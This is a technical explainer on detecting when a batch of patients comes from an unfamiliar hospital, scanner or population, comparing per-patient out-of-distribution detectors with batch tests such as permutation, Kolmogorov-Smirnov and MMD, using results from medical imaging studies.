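# Detecting When a Batch of Patients Comes from an Unfamiliar Hospital, Scanner or Population

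## Why patients reach a diagnostic model in batches from one source

A diagnostic AI model uses a medical image or record to assess disease, for example by estimating the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Its developers train it on cases with known diagnoses, then validate it by measuring how often it is right on further cases. A hospital that installs the model relies on this measured accuracy, which applies only to the extent that the hospital's patients resemble those in the validation data. Any difference between the hospital's data and the validation data is called a distribution shift.

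Much of the work on detecting distribution shift uses out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags individual inputs that are unlikely under the training or validation data. Batch monitoring evaluates a batch of patients or images together, such as one night's scans. A batch is homogeneous if all its members come from one source, which can be a hospital, scanner, patient group or single patient. Such a batch can come from a population on which nobody has tested the model, even if every patient in it would pass an individual check. To detect this, a monitor compares the whole batch with a reference set, usually the validation data.

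### How deployment sorts patients by source

Hospitals install a model one at a time, so the first weeks of data from a new installation all come from one place. Within a large hospital group, the data also divides by site and scanner. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) tested a model at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on images from 32 sites and 37 scanners of two makes.

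Each scanner has its own queue, and a queue tends to hold one kind of patient. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta, while the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the portable images from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The researchers learned of the two manufacturers only when they later went through the images by hand.

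Clinics select patients too. A screening camp examines one community in a day or two, often with one camera and one operator. A specialist clinic sees patients whom another doctor has already selected. The patients in the Moorfields study, for example, had symptoms that suggested disease of the macula, the central part of the retina. Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue in runs, so the slides in one run share their chemicals and scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists biopsy technique, tissue preparation and cutting, staining protocol and scanning among the things that differ between centres.

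The narrowest source is a single patient, who can supply many images. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that Zech and colleagues used holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 people, an average of 3.6 each, and one retinal scan in the Moorfields study consists of 128 slices. So a batch of 200 images may come from far fewer than 200 patients.

Validation usually mixes sources instead of testing on a batch from just one. Developers pool the images they have, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing, so the test set has the same mixture of sources as the training set. This makes the model look more accurate than it would be on images from a new source. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) replaced the shuffle with a split that deliberately makes the test images dissimilar to the training images, and applied it to twelve pathology models.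 Accuracy fell and varied more from one test portion to the next.

### Two draws instead of one

Two levels of sampling describe the situation. Let P_k stand for the distribution of patients at hospital k, that is, how often each combination of an image x and a true diagnosis y turns up there. Let Q stand for the population of hospitals. Nature then makes two kinds of draw:

- a hospital from the population: P_k ~ Q
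- n patients from that hospital: (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) ~ P_k

All n patients in a homogeneous batch come from one randomly drawn hospital, while in a shuffled batch the hospital is drawn separately for each patient.

In an invented example, a company has validated a retinal screening model on equal numbers of patients from 12 hospitals, so its reference set follows the mixture (P₁ + … + P₁₂)/12. The model now receives a batch of 200 patients every night, all from one hospital, which may be one of the twelve or a thirteenth. A random batch of 200 from the mixture would contain about 17 patients from each hospital, and the chance of all 200 coming from the same hospital is about 12⁻¹⁹⁹. Unless the company also broke its results down by hospital, the validation didn't test the model on the kind of batch it now receives.

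An average error rate can hide a much higher rate at one hospital. Suppose the model misjudges 4% of patients at eleven of the hospitals and 30% at the twelfth. Validation gives an error rate of about 6%, so a shuffled batch of 200 patients would contain about 12 errors, while a night's batch of 200 from the twelfth hospital would contain about 60.

The same arithmetic applies to anything a monitor might measure, such as the average brightness of the images. Say that patients within a hospital vary around their hospital's average with variance σ², and that the hospitals' averages vary among themselves with variance τ². The variance of a batch's average is then

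- (τ² + σ²)/n for a shuffled batch
- τ² + σ²/n for a homogeneous batch

With σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and n = 200, the first is 0.0055 and the second is 0.105, about nineteen times as much. Adding patients shrinks only the σ² term in the second. We can learn a good deal about one hospital from 200 of its patients, but they count as only one observation of hospitals in general.

Statisticians call items exchangeable when their order carries no information, so any of them was equally likely to be the newest. Patients in a shuffled pool are exchangeable, but those from a single hospital are usually exchangeable only with each other, not with the pool.

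### What differs from one hospital to the next

Four kinds of difference matter, and they call for different remedies.

An acquisition shift comes from the scanner, protocol, staining or processing rather than the patients. Pathology gives the clearest example because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two scanners. The tissue is identical, but according to *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), differences in optics, focus, compression and colour processing can still change the features a model extracts from it.

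In a subgroup shift, the reference set already contains every kind of patient in the new batch, and only the proportions differ. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while those from a third source in the same study, the Indiana University network, were all of outpatients. A model validated on a pool of the two would have been tested on both kinds of patient, but a batch from Indiana would contain only one. The shift does harm when the model's accuracy differs between the groups, as it can between ethnic groups in retinal screening.

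A prevalence change alters how common the disease is, p(y), but not how diseased or healthy images look. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap is probably due to labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels included cases in which the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

The fourth kind is a changed link between image and disease, so that the same image now implies something different about the patient. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was trained on data from before the vaccines. Once most patients are vaccinated, the model dangerously overestimates their risk. A change in prevalence also alters what an image implies, but Bayes' rule can correct for it once the new prevalence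 is known. Correcting for a changed link requires new outcome data. If the images themselves stay the same, a monitor that checks only images can't detect the change.

In real hospitals, differences in equipment and prevalence occur together. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used equipment from different manufacturers and also differed in prevalence.

A batch test is a statistical test of whether a whole batch differs from the reference set. It starts from a null hypothesis, in the simplest case that the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, and reduces the comparison to one number. The p-value is the probability of a number at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, its false-alarm rate, the share of familiar batches on which it raises an alarm, is at most 5%. Its detection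 rate, or statistical power, is the share of unfamiliar batches on which it raises an alarm.

The usual measure of a diagnostic model's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A harmful shift is one that worsens a specified performance measure, such as the AUC.

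### What a new hospital or scanner did to accuracy

Zech and colleagues trained the same type of image network on chest X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both together. They tested each version on patients who were not in its training data, at those two institutions and in Indiana. The study covered 158,323 images. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
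|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The jointly trained model, in the bottom row, scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, well above its score at either hospital in that pool. The pooled score can be higher because the AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and many of the pooled pairs match a sick patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from the other. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the rest came from NIH, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets most of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues tried that rule, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

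A batch from a single source contains no such pairs, so for a night of patients from NIH alone, the relevant figure is 0.733, not 0.931.

To test whether the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the model's score on the pooled test but lowered it in Indiana. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

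A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Part of the signal came from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The Indiana results call for some caution because the test set had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The two single-hospital models also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but chance could explain the differences. Performance dropped significantly in only three of the five comparisons between home and outside data.

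In the Moorfields study, the patients came from the same hospital group but the scanner changed. De Fauw and colleagues had built a two-stage system for optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan of the retina. The first network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes of tissue and image artefact, and the second uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral urgency. The developers trained the first network on 877 partly hand-labelled scans and the second on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses, all from Topcon scanners. On 997 further patients, the system made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of cases, about as often as the hospital's two best retina specialists.

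The developers then ran the system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, the second most common device at the hospital, and the error rate was 46.6%. The unfamiliar texture of the images had caused the first stage to mark retinal layers that were not there. The developers retrained only that stage, using 152 scans from the new device, and the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. The increase in errors depends on the device. On scans from a third make, Zeiss, the original system had an error rate of 16.4%.

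Nine of the 37 scanners at Moorfields were of the Heidelberg type. If every scanner had seen the same number of patients, the original system's average error rate would have been about 15%, which was not the actual rate on any of the machines. The failure on the Heidelberg scanners was severe enough to show in single scans, where five copies of the first-stage network produced five very different maps of the same eye. It was also easy to fix once someone knew which device caused it.

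### Current models still encode the medical centre

Both of those systems date from 2018, and models have since grown much larger. The best measurements on recent models come from pathology, where developers now mostly build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on large numbers of tissue images without diagnostic labels. The network converts each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a developer trains a small classifier on those numbers for a particular diagnosis.

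Models trained on large, varied sets of slides can still encode which hospital a slide came from. Kömen and colleagues explain that training without labels rewards a network for capturing any regular difference between images, and laboratories differ in regular ways. The training data are also less varied than their volume suggests. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that most leading models learned from the slides of one institution or a small number of health systems.

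*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 tiles from five centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the representations of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. The researchers also examined the mistakes of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training tiles. When this classifier made a mistake using Phikon-v2, the closest tile with the wrong label came from the same centre as the patient's tile in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

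Later, larger comparisons gave similar results. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres, and BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found 91–100% for 20 models on lymph-node tissue. Their comparison included a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the centre could be identified from its representation 91% of the time. The images evidently contain a signal of where they came from, which a network can pick up without being trained on pathology.

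The scanner often accounts for much of the similarity within a batch. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots Phikon-v2's representations of tissue from five Dutch centres. The three centres that shared a scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters. The grouping was unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. For a monitor, the source that matters may therefore be the scanner rather than the hospital.

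A representation that reveals the centre can lead to wrong diagnoses if centre and disease are correlated in the data used to train the final classifier. Grisi and colleagues tested four whole-slide models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. They strengthened the correlation step by step and recorded how much of its above-chance performance each classifier lost. On new slides from the same centres, the average loss over the steps ranged from 6.5% for the best model to 24.5% for the worst. On slides from other centres, one model gained 4.8% and the other three lost between 8.3% and 12.6%. Because the researchers created the correlation deliberately, these figures show how susceptible each model is. The loss in a real hospital depends on how strongly centre and disease are correlated in the training data. Individual errors can still be serious. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently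 labelled a plainly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital whose training tiles were mostly healthy.

The AUC does not always reflect all the harm from a change of scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning* cites a controlled experiment in which different scanners scanned identical slides. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities changed. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed probability would then treat different people depending on the scanner.

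*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

Developers have also begun training models to remove information about the centre from their representations. The usual measure of success is the robustness index. Among the tiles closest to a given tile, it counts those with the same tissue class from another centre and those with another tissue class from the same centre. The index is the first count divided by the sum of both, so 1 is ideal. The 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Filiot and colleagues raised the average of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 by further training. In November 2026,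 *Contrastive fine-tuning* introduced SPECTRA, which trains a network to give matching representations to the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners. It raised the index of all seven models tested to between 0.84 and 0.91 and hardly changed how well the representations separated the tissue classes.

These are large gains, but at 0.9 one in ten of the counted neighbours still matches on the hospital and not on the tissue. The training also addresses only stains and scanners. It cannot help when a hospital treats different patients, has a higher rate of the disease or keeps its records differently. Such differences also affect models that use no images. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions for both intensive-care patients and people at risk of falling were worse for patients unlike those in the development data.

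## What is missed when each patient is checked separately

The usual safeguard against unfamiliar data is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks each image on its own. It can catch an image that is unusual in itself, but it fails when every image in a batch looks ordinary and only the mix of images has changed. The rate of false flags can also differ widely between hospitals, even though the developer appears to fix it in advance.

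### A score, a threshold and a flag

A per-patient check gives each image x a score s(x), which is higher the more unusual the image looks. If s(x) exceeds a threshold t, the check flags the image, and a human reader normally reviews it. The developer sets t so that a fixed share of the images in the pooled validation data, often 5%, score above it. Those images are all familiar, so this share is the false-flag rate, the proportion of familiar patients that the check flags by mistake.

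Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Confidence-based detectors use the outputs of the diagnostic model, on the assumption that its top probability is lower for unfamiliar images. The model produces a raw number zᵢ for each possible diagnosis i and converts these numbers into probabilities:

- pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Normally T = 1, and the simplest score is 1 minus the largest pᵢ. ODIN, a widely used detector, sets T higher, which evens out the probabilities. It also alters every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability. This tends to affect familiar images more, which makes unfamiliar ones easier to separate.

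Feature-based detectors use the model's internal representation of the image, f(x), instead of its final answer. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average representation μ of the reference images:

- s(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference representations. Dividing by it gives less weight to deviations in directions where the reference images vary a lot.

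Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

### Current detectors often miss a change of scanner

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest medical comparison, testing 24 detectors on 14 datasets. It attached the detectors to three models: one that recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, one that recognises instruments in gall-bladder surgery, and one that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by brain MRI.

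For the tissue model, two of the test sets differed from the reference mainly in the scanner. On these, 23 of the 24 detectors had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.60, little better than guessing. The exception, MDSEns, reached 0.99. It combines Mahalanobis distances from all layers of the network, including the early layers that respond to colours and edges. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading because it did much worse when the tumour type changed but not the scanner or institution. That may not matter to someone who wants to detect new scanners. The larger problem is that MDSEns learns how to weight the layers from examples that include unfamiliar images, and a hospital seldom has examples from a scanner it has not yet encountered.

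The brain scans were easier. One test set came from a scanner withheld from training, and another used a different type of MRI sequence. Four feature-based detectors scored above 0.96 on these sets, as did ViM, which combines the internal representation with the model's outputs. The simple confidence score reached only 0.37, and an AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

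Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, found the same reversal in CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. They trained models to predict survival and relapse on scans with one range of scanner settings, then tested them on scans with another, varying pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current in turn. Averaged over the four settings, the AUCs of nine standard detectors lay between 0.41 and 0.55, depending on the detector and the outcome. The detectors use large raw outputs as a sign of confidence, but in a survival model these outputs encode risk over time. A score based on the predicted risk did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.59.

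These misses could matter to patients. When the exposure time changed, the concordance index of the model that predicts distant relapse fell from 0.89 to 0.59. This index measures how well a model ranks patients by time to an event, and guessing scores 0.5. The best of the nine detectors had an AUC of 0.55 on the same scans. Each test set held only 100 patients, so the individual figures are rough. Azizmalayeri reports a similar pattern for records without images, where existing detectors found the obvious cases but performed poorly on subtler shifts.

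### Ordinary patients in an unusual batch

Better scores would help with new scanners but not with a subgroup shift, where each patient is of a familiar kind. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with ODIN and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

They ran two versions of the experiment, and in both the new data consisted entirely of 5s. In the first, they removed the 5s from the reference data and trained a classifier on the other nine digits. In the second, they left the 5s in and trained another on all ten. Both classifiers correctly identified about 98% of the digits they were trained to recognize. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of the reference images.

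| Reference data | New data | AUC of ODIN | Share of 5s flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits except 5 | Only 5s | 0.96 | 80% |
| All digits | Only 5s | 0.44 | 4% |

The 4% in the second row is about what a working detector should produce, because each 5 is familiar and the threshold flags 5% of familiar images. Counting the flags would not have exposed the batch either, since the detector would flag about 8 of 200 images if they were all 5s and about 10 of 200 in an ordinary mixture. Koch and colleagues confirmed the result with other detectors and subgroup shifts.

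Changing the threshold does not fix this, because the score depends only on the image. A 5 gets the same score whether the rest of the batch is all 5s or a mixture of digits. If the developer lowers t until ODIN flags half the 5s in the new batch, ODIN will also flag half the 5s in ordinary batches and, because its AUC is 0.44, roughly half of everything else.

A developer who knew in advance that 5s were the risk could build a score that ranks every 5 above every other digit. If a tenth of the reference images are 5s, this score separates a batch of 5s from the reference images with an AUC of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With t set to flag the usual 5% of reference images, it flags half the 5s wherever they occur. A doctor still couldn't tell from a single flag whether the batch is unusual, but could tell from the number of flags, because a batch of 200 5s would produce about 100 instead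 of the expected 10. The developer would also have to choose the right subgroup beforehand.

Koch and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real tissue. They used Camelyon17, a public collection of 50 lymph node slides from five hospitals, cut into small patches of which about half contain tumour. The reference data were the mixture of hospitals. For the new data, they chose a hospital on which their tumour classifier was less accurate and increased its representation by a factor of 5, 10 or 100, with a factor of 1 as the control. If all five hospitals had started with equal shares, a factor of 5 would bring that hospital to 56% of the patches and a factor of 100 to 96%. A batch test detected the shift reliably, even though the reference data already included patches from that hospital and none of its patches was therefore unfamiliar.

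In a larger study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, the same group (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such a shift can reduce accuracy. They trained a tumour detector on patches from all five hospitals. It classified 86.0% of the pooled test patches correctly, but accuracy ranged from 92.6% at the best hospital to 75.9% at the worst. A batch of 200 patches from the worst hospital would contain about 48 errors, rather than the 28 expected from the pooled accuracy, even though the model had trained on patches from that hospital. The number of patches from each hospital did not appear to explain the gap.

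The differences were smaller for photographs of the retina. A model that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale was right for 86.8% of all test images, 81.0% of images from Indian patients and 84.5% of images with only adequate quality. A clinic whose older camera takes mostly adequate pictures would get the lower accuracy every day, although no single picture would look unusual compared with the validation data.

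### A 5% false-flag rate can mean 38% at one hospital

The threshold itself also behaves differently when patients arrive by hospital. Take the retinal screening model from the earlier example, with equal numbers of validation patients from 12 hospitals and a threshold that flags 5% of the pool. Write αₖ for the false-flag rate at hospital k. The developer has fixed only the average:

- (α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₂)/12 = 5%

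Suppose eleven of the hospitals use similar cameras and the twelfth has an unusual one. The rates could then be 2% at each of the eleven and 38% at the twelfth, which average (11 × 2 + 38)/12 = 5%. A Mahalanobis score could easily produce this split. Filiot and colleagues found that representations of tissue from different scanners can form separate clusters, and a score based on distance from the pooled average is highest for the cluster furthest from it.

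Going by the developer's figure, each hospital should get 10 false flags from its 200 patients a night. Instead, the twelfth hospital gets 76 and the others get 4 each. If the model reads the unusual camera well, staff at the twelfth hospital review 76 patients a night for no benefit, and they will probably start to ignore the flags. At the other eleven, the threshold is stricter than intended, so the check will miss more of the patients who are unusual.

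The imbalance could be worse. With 12 hospitals of equal size, a pooled rate of 5% could mean 60% at one hospital and 0% at the rest. With 20, the check could flag every patient at one hospital and none at the others, and still meet its specification. Validating on more patients from the same hospitals would make the average more precise, but it would not make the rates more equal.

An alarm set to trigger when a night's flags far exceed 10 would go off every night at the twelfth hospital, even though that hospital was part of the validation. At the other hospitals, it would miss a fault that raised the count from 4 to 10. A separate threshold for each hospital would equalise the rates at the twelve, given enough patients from each, but a thirteenth hospital would have no threshold of its own.

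### Judging the group instead of the patient

The alternative is to give the whole batch a single score. *Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two approaches by the number of images, n, that a detector evaluates together. Detection is point-wise when n = 1, as in the per-patient checks above, and group-wise when n ≥ 2, as in a batch test.

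An early group-wise method for neural networks came from a puzzle about generative models, which learn a probability density p(x) over images. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, so a low p(x) did not reliably identify unfamiliar images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that the most probable images are different from the typical ones.

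Their illustration is a normal distribution in d dimensions whose centre is a plain grey image. The density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume near it, so nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from it, which is about 55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. The grey image therefore has a higher density than any image the distribution will realistically produce. The typical set is the region where samples actually fall. Its members have −log p(x) close to the average, which is the entropy H.

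The typicality test applies this idea to a batch of M images in three steps:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Compute the same average over the new batch and take the absolute difference, ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H|.
3. Draw many batches of M images at random from held-out validation data, compute ε̂ for each, and raise an alarm if the new batch exceeds the 99th percentile of these values.

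Because the test uses the absolute difference, it flags batches that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Averaging also removes much of the variation between individual images, so a small but consistent difference becomes detectable as M grows. Nalisnick and colleagues measured the detection rate at three batch sizes.

| Model trained on | New batch | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
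|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Pictures of clothing | Letters of the alphabet | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false-alarm rate was about 1% for the first two models and 3–5% for the third. In the first two rows, the evidence goes from weak with two images to fairly strong with 25. A plain t-test on the same densities did about as well as the typicality test, so most of the gain comes from pooling the images and checking for densities that are too high as well as too low.

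The third row shows a limit that larger batches do not remove. The densities of the letters had almost the same distribution as those of the clothing, and the test uses only their average. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the detection rate approaches 100% for large batches unless the typical set of the new data lies inside that of the model. The test can therefore detect a hospital batch of individually ordinary patients, which ODIN could not, but only if their average density differs from that of the pool. The third step also causes a problem in a clinic, because it shuffles the validation images and so sets a threshold that is too tight for batches in which all the patients share a hospital.

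### Are batches from a single source realistic?

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that the main limitation of group-wise methods is that data in most practical applications do not arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. This objection is fair for a website that receives photographs from millions of unrelated users.

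In medicine, a batch often comes from a single source, as with a newly installed model, a scanner's queue or a screening camp. The shift can also be lasting. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of a tool built on varied data but then used mostly in hospitals with poorer image acquisition.

Teleradiology is the clearest exception, because a service that reads scans remotely for many hospitals may have dozens of sources in its nightly queue. One new client with an unfamiliar scanner might supply a tenth of the images. A batch test's false-alarm rate does not depend on unfamiliar batches coming from a single source, but the test is less likely to detect the new scanner in a mixed batch. Suppose the new scanner shifts the average of some measurement by half a standard deviation. If the patients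 are independent, a simple test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 32 of them to detect the shift 80% of the time when the whole batch comes from the new scanner. When only a tenth of the batch does, the shift in the average is a tenth as large, and the test needs about 3,100 patients.

The service can usually avoid this by sorting the queue. Medical image files normally carry a header that records the institution and scanner, so software can rebuild a separate batch for each client. A small client may then need several nights to fill a batch. Sorting fails if somebody has stripped the header to protect privacy, or if the images need to be sorted by something the header doesn't record, such as patient group.

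Batch tests can detect less extreme mixtures even without sorting. In 2023, Koch and colleagues oversampled lower-quality retinal images by a factor of five, which by the proportions in their data would raise the share of these images from about 40% to about 77%. Their best batch test detected the change reliably. The objection therefore holds for an unsorted queue with a small unfamiliar minority. In such a queue, an alarm would also not show which patients had caused it.

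### What per-patient checks still catch

Per-patient checks are, however, better suited to catching a single foreign image. If one abdominal scan enters a batch of 200 brain scans, it shifts the batch average by only 1/200 of its own deviation, so a batch test will probably miss it. A per-patient check can stop the scan before the model's answer reaches a doctor, without waiting for the batch to fill. Koch and colleagues criticize per-patient checks in their 2022 paper but still want them in every safety-critical system.

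The wrong body part is the easiest case for a good detector. When Gutbrod and colleagues gave the brain model MRI scans of hearts and abdomens, five detectors separated them from brain scans with an AUC of 1.00, but the simple confidence score reached only 0.78. Detection was worse in surgical video, where 23 of the 24 detectors scored 0.72 or less at separating frames of bowel polyps and cataract operations from frames of gall-bladder surgery.

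Checking each patient separately also suits damaged or marked images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that a new device or site can be identified from metadata, whereas ink on the skin or a colour chart beside a mole appears only in the image. They tested 40 detectors on such artefacts, and most detected them better when they resembled what the model was trained to examine. For a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

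Among the missed marks, purple ink lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink lowered it by 9. Anthony and colleagues trace part of the problem to the covariance term in the score. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the reference images already differ a lot, and colour tends to vary along those directions. A clinic that relies on a per-patient check should therefore test it with the pens and colour charts that its own staff use.

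## Testing a whole batch against a reference set

A batch test compares a new batch with the reference set. It turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), combines the features of both sets into one statistic, converts the statistic into a p-value, and raises an alarm if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The test needs no diagnoses for the new patients, so a hospital can run it the same night.

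### Choosing the features

The features determine which differences a test can detect. Raw pixels contain the most information, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and classical tests work poorly on so many at once. The file header takes the least work to use. It records the scanner and its settings, and often the patient's age and sex, but not a dirty lens or a new way of positioning patients.

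The diagnostic model has few outputs, such as its probabilities for the five grades of diabetic eye disease, and they bear directly on the diagnosis. A test on these outputs will miss a new population that receives similar predictions. The model's internal representation is a compromise, with a few hundred to a few thousand numbers per image.

Two tests on the same data can disagree if they use different representations, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out. Some monitors therefore use several kinds of feature. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one, CheXstray, which compares header data, image features and model outputs with a reference set.

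### Getting a p-value by shuffling

Suppose the feature is an image's brightness, and four reference images score 1, 2, 3 and 6 while four new ones score 5, 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 3 and 7.25, a difference of 4.25. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. It pools the eight images and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 possible splits, 4 give a difference of at least 4.25 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057, and the test does not raise an alarm.

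With hundreds of images there are too many splits to go through, so the program shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 999 times, and computes:

- p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used 60 to 80 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was between 0.012 and 0.016. A result could therefore be significant at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

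Shuffling works with any statistic. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit as long as a familiar batch is a random sample from the same pool as the reference set. A batch from one familiar hospital is not such a sample, so it can cause false alarms.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single number in two sets. Let F_X(t) be the share of reference images with a value of t or less, and F_Y(t) the same share in the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

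- D = maxₜ |F_X(t) − F_Y(t)|

Suppose a retinal model gives 60% of the reference images a probability above 0.9 of being healthy, but only 45% of the new images. If no other threshold gives a larger gap, D = 0.15. A standard formula gives the p-value without shuffling, and it is about 0.21 with 100 images in each set and about 0.00003 with 500 in each.

A model with five output probabilities needs five tests, which makes a false alarm more likely than with a single test. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the p-value limit by the number of tests, so the monitor raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is 0.05/5 = 0.01 or less. With 500 images in each set, D then has to reach 0.103 instead of 0.086. This is stricter than necessary, because the five probabilities add up to 1 and tend to change together.

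*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several alternatives to the KS test. One is the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to extreme values and might suit a rare disease that affects only the highest scores.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares entire lists of features at once. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for images with identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart:

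- k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The squared MMD compares similarity within the two sets with similarity between them:

- MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different reference images, and y and y′ are two different images from the batch. If both sets come from the same distribution, two images from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, and the result is close to 0.

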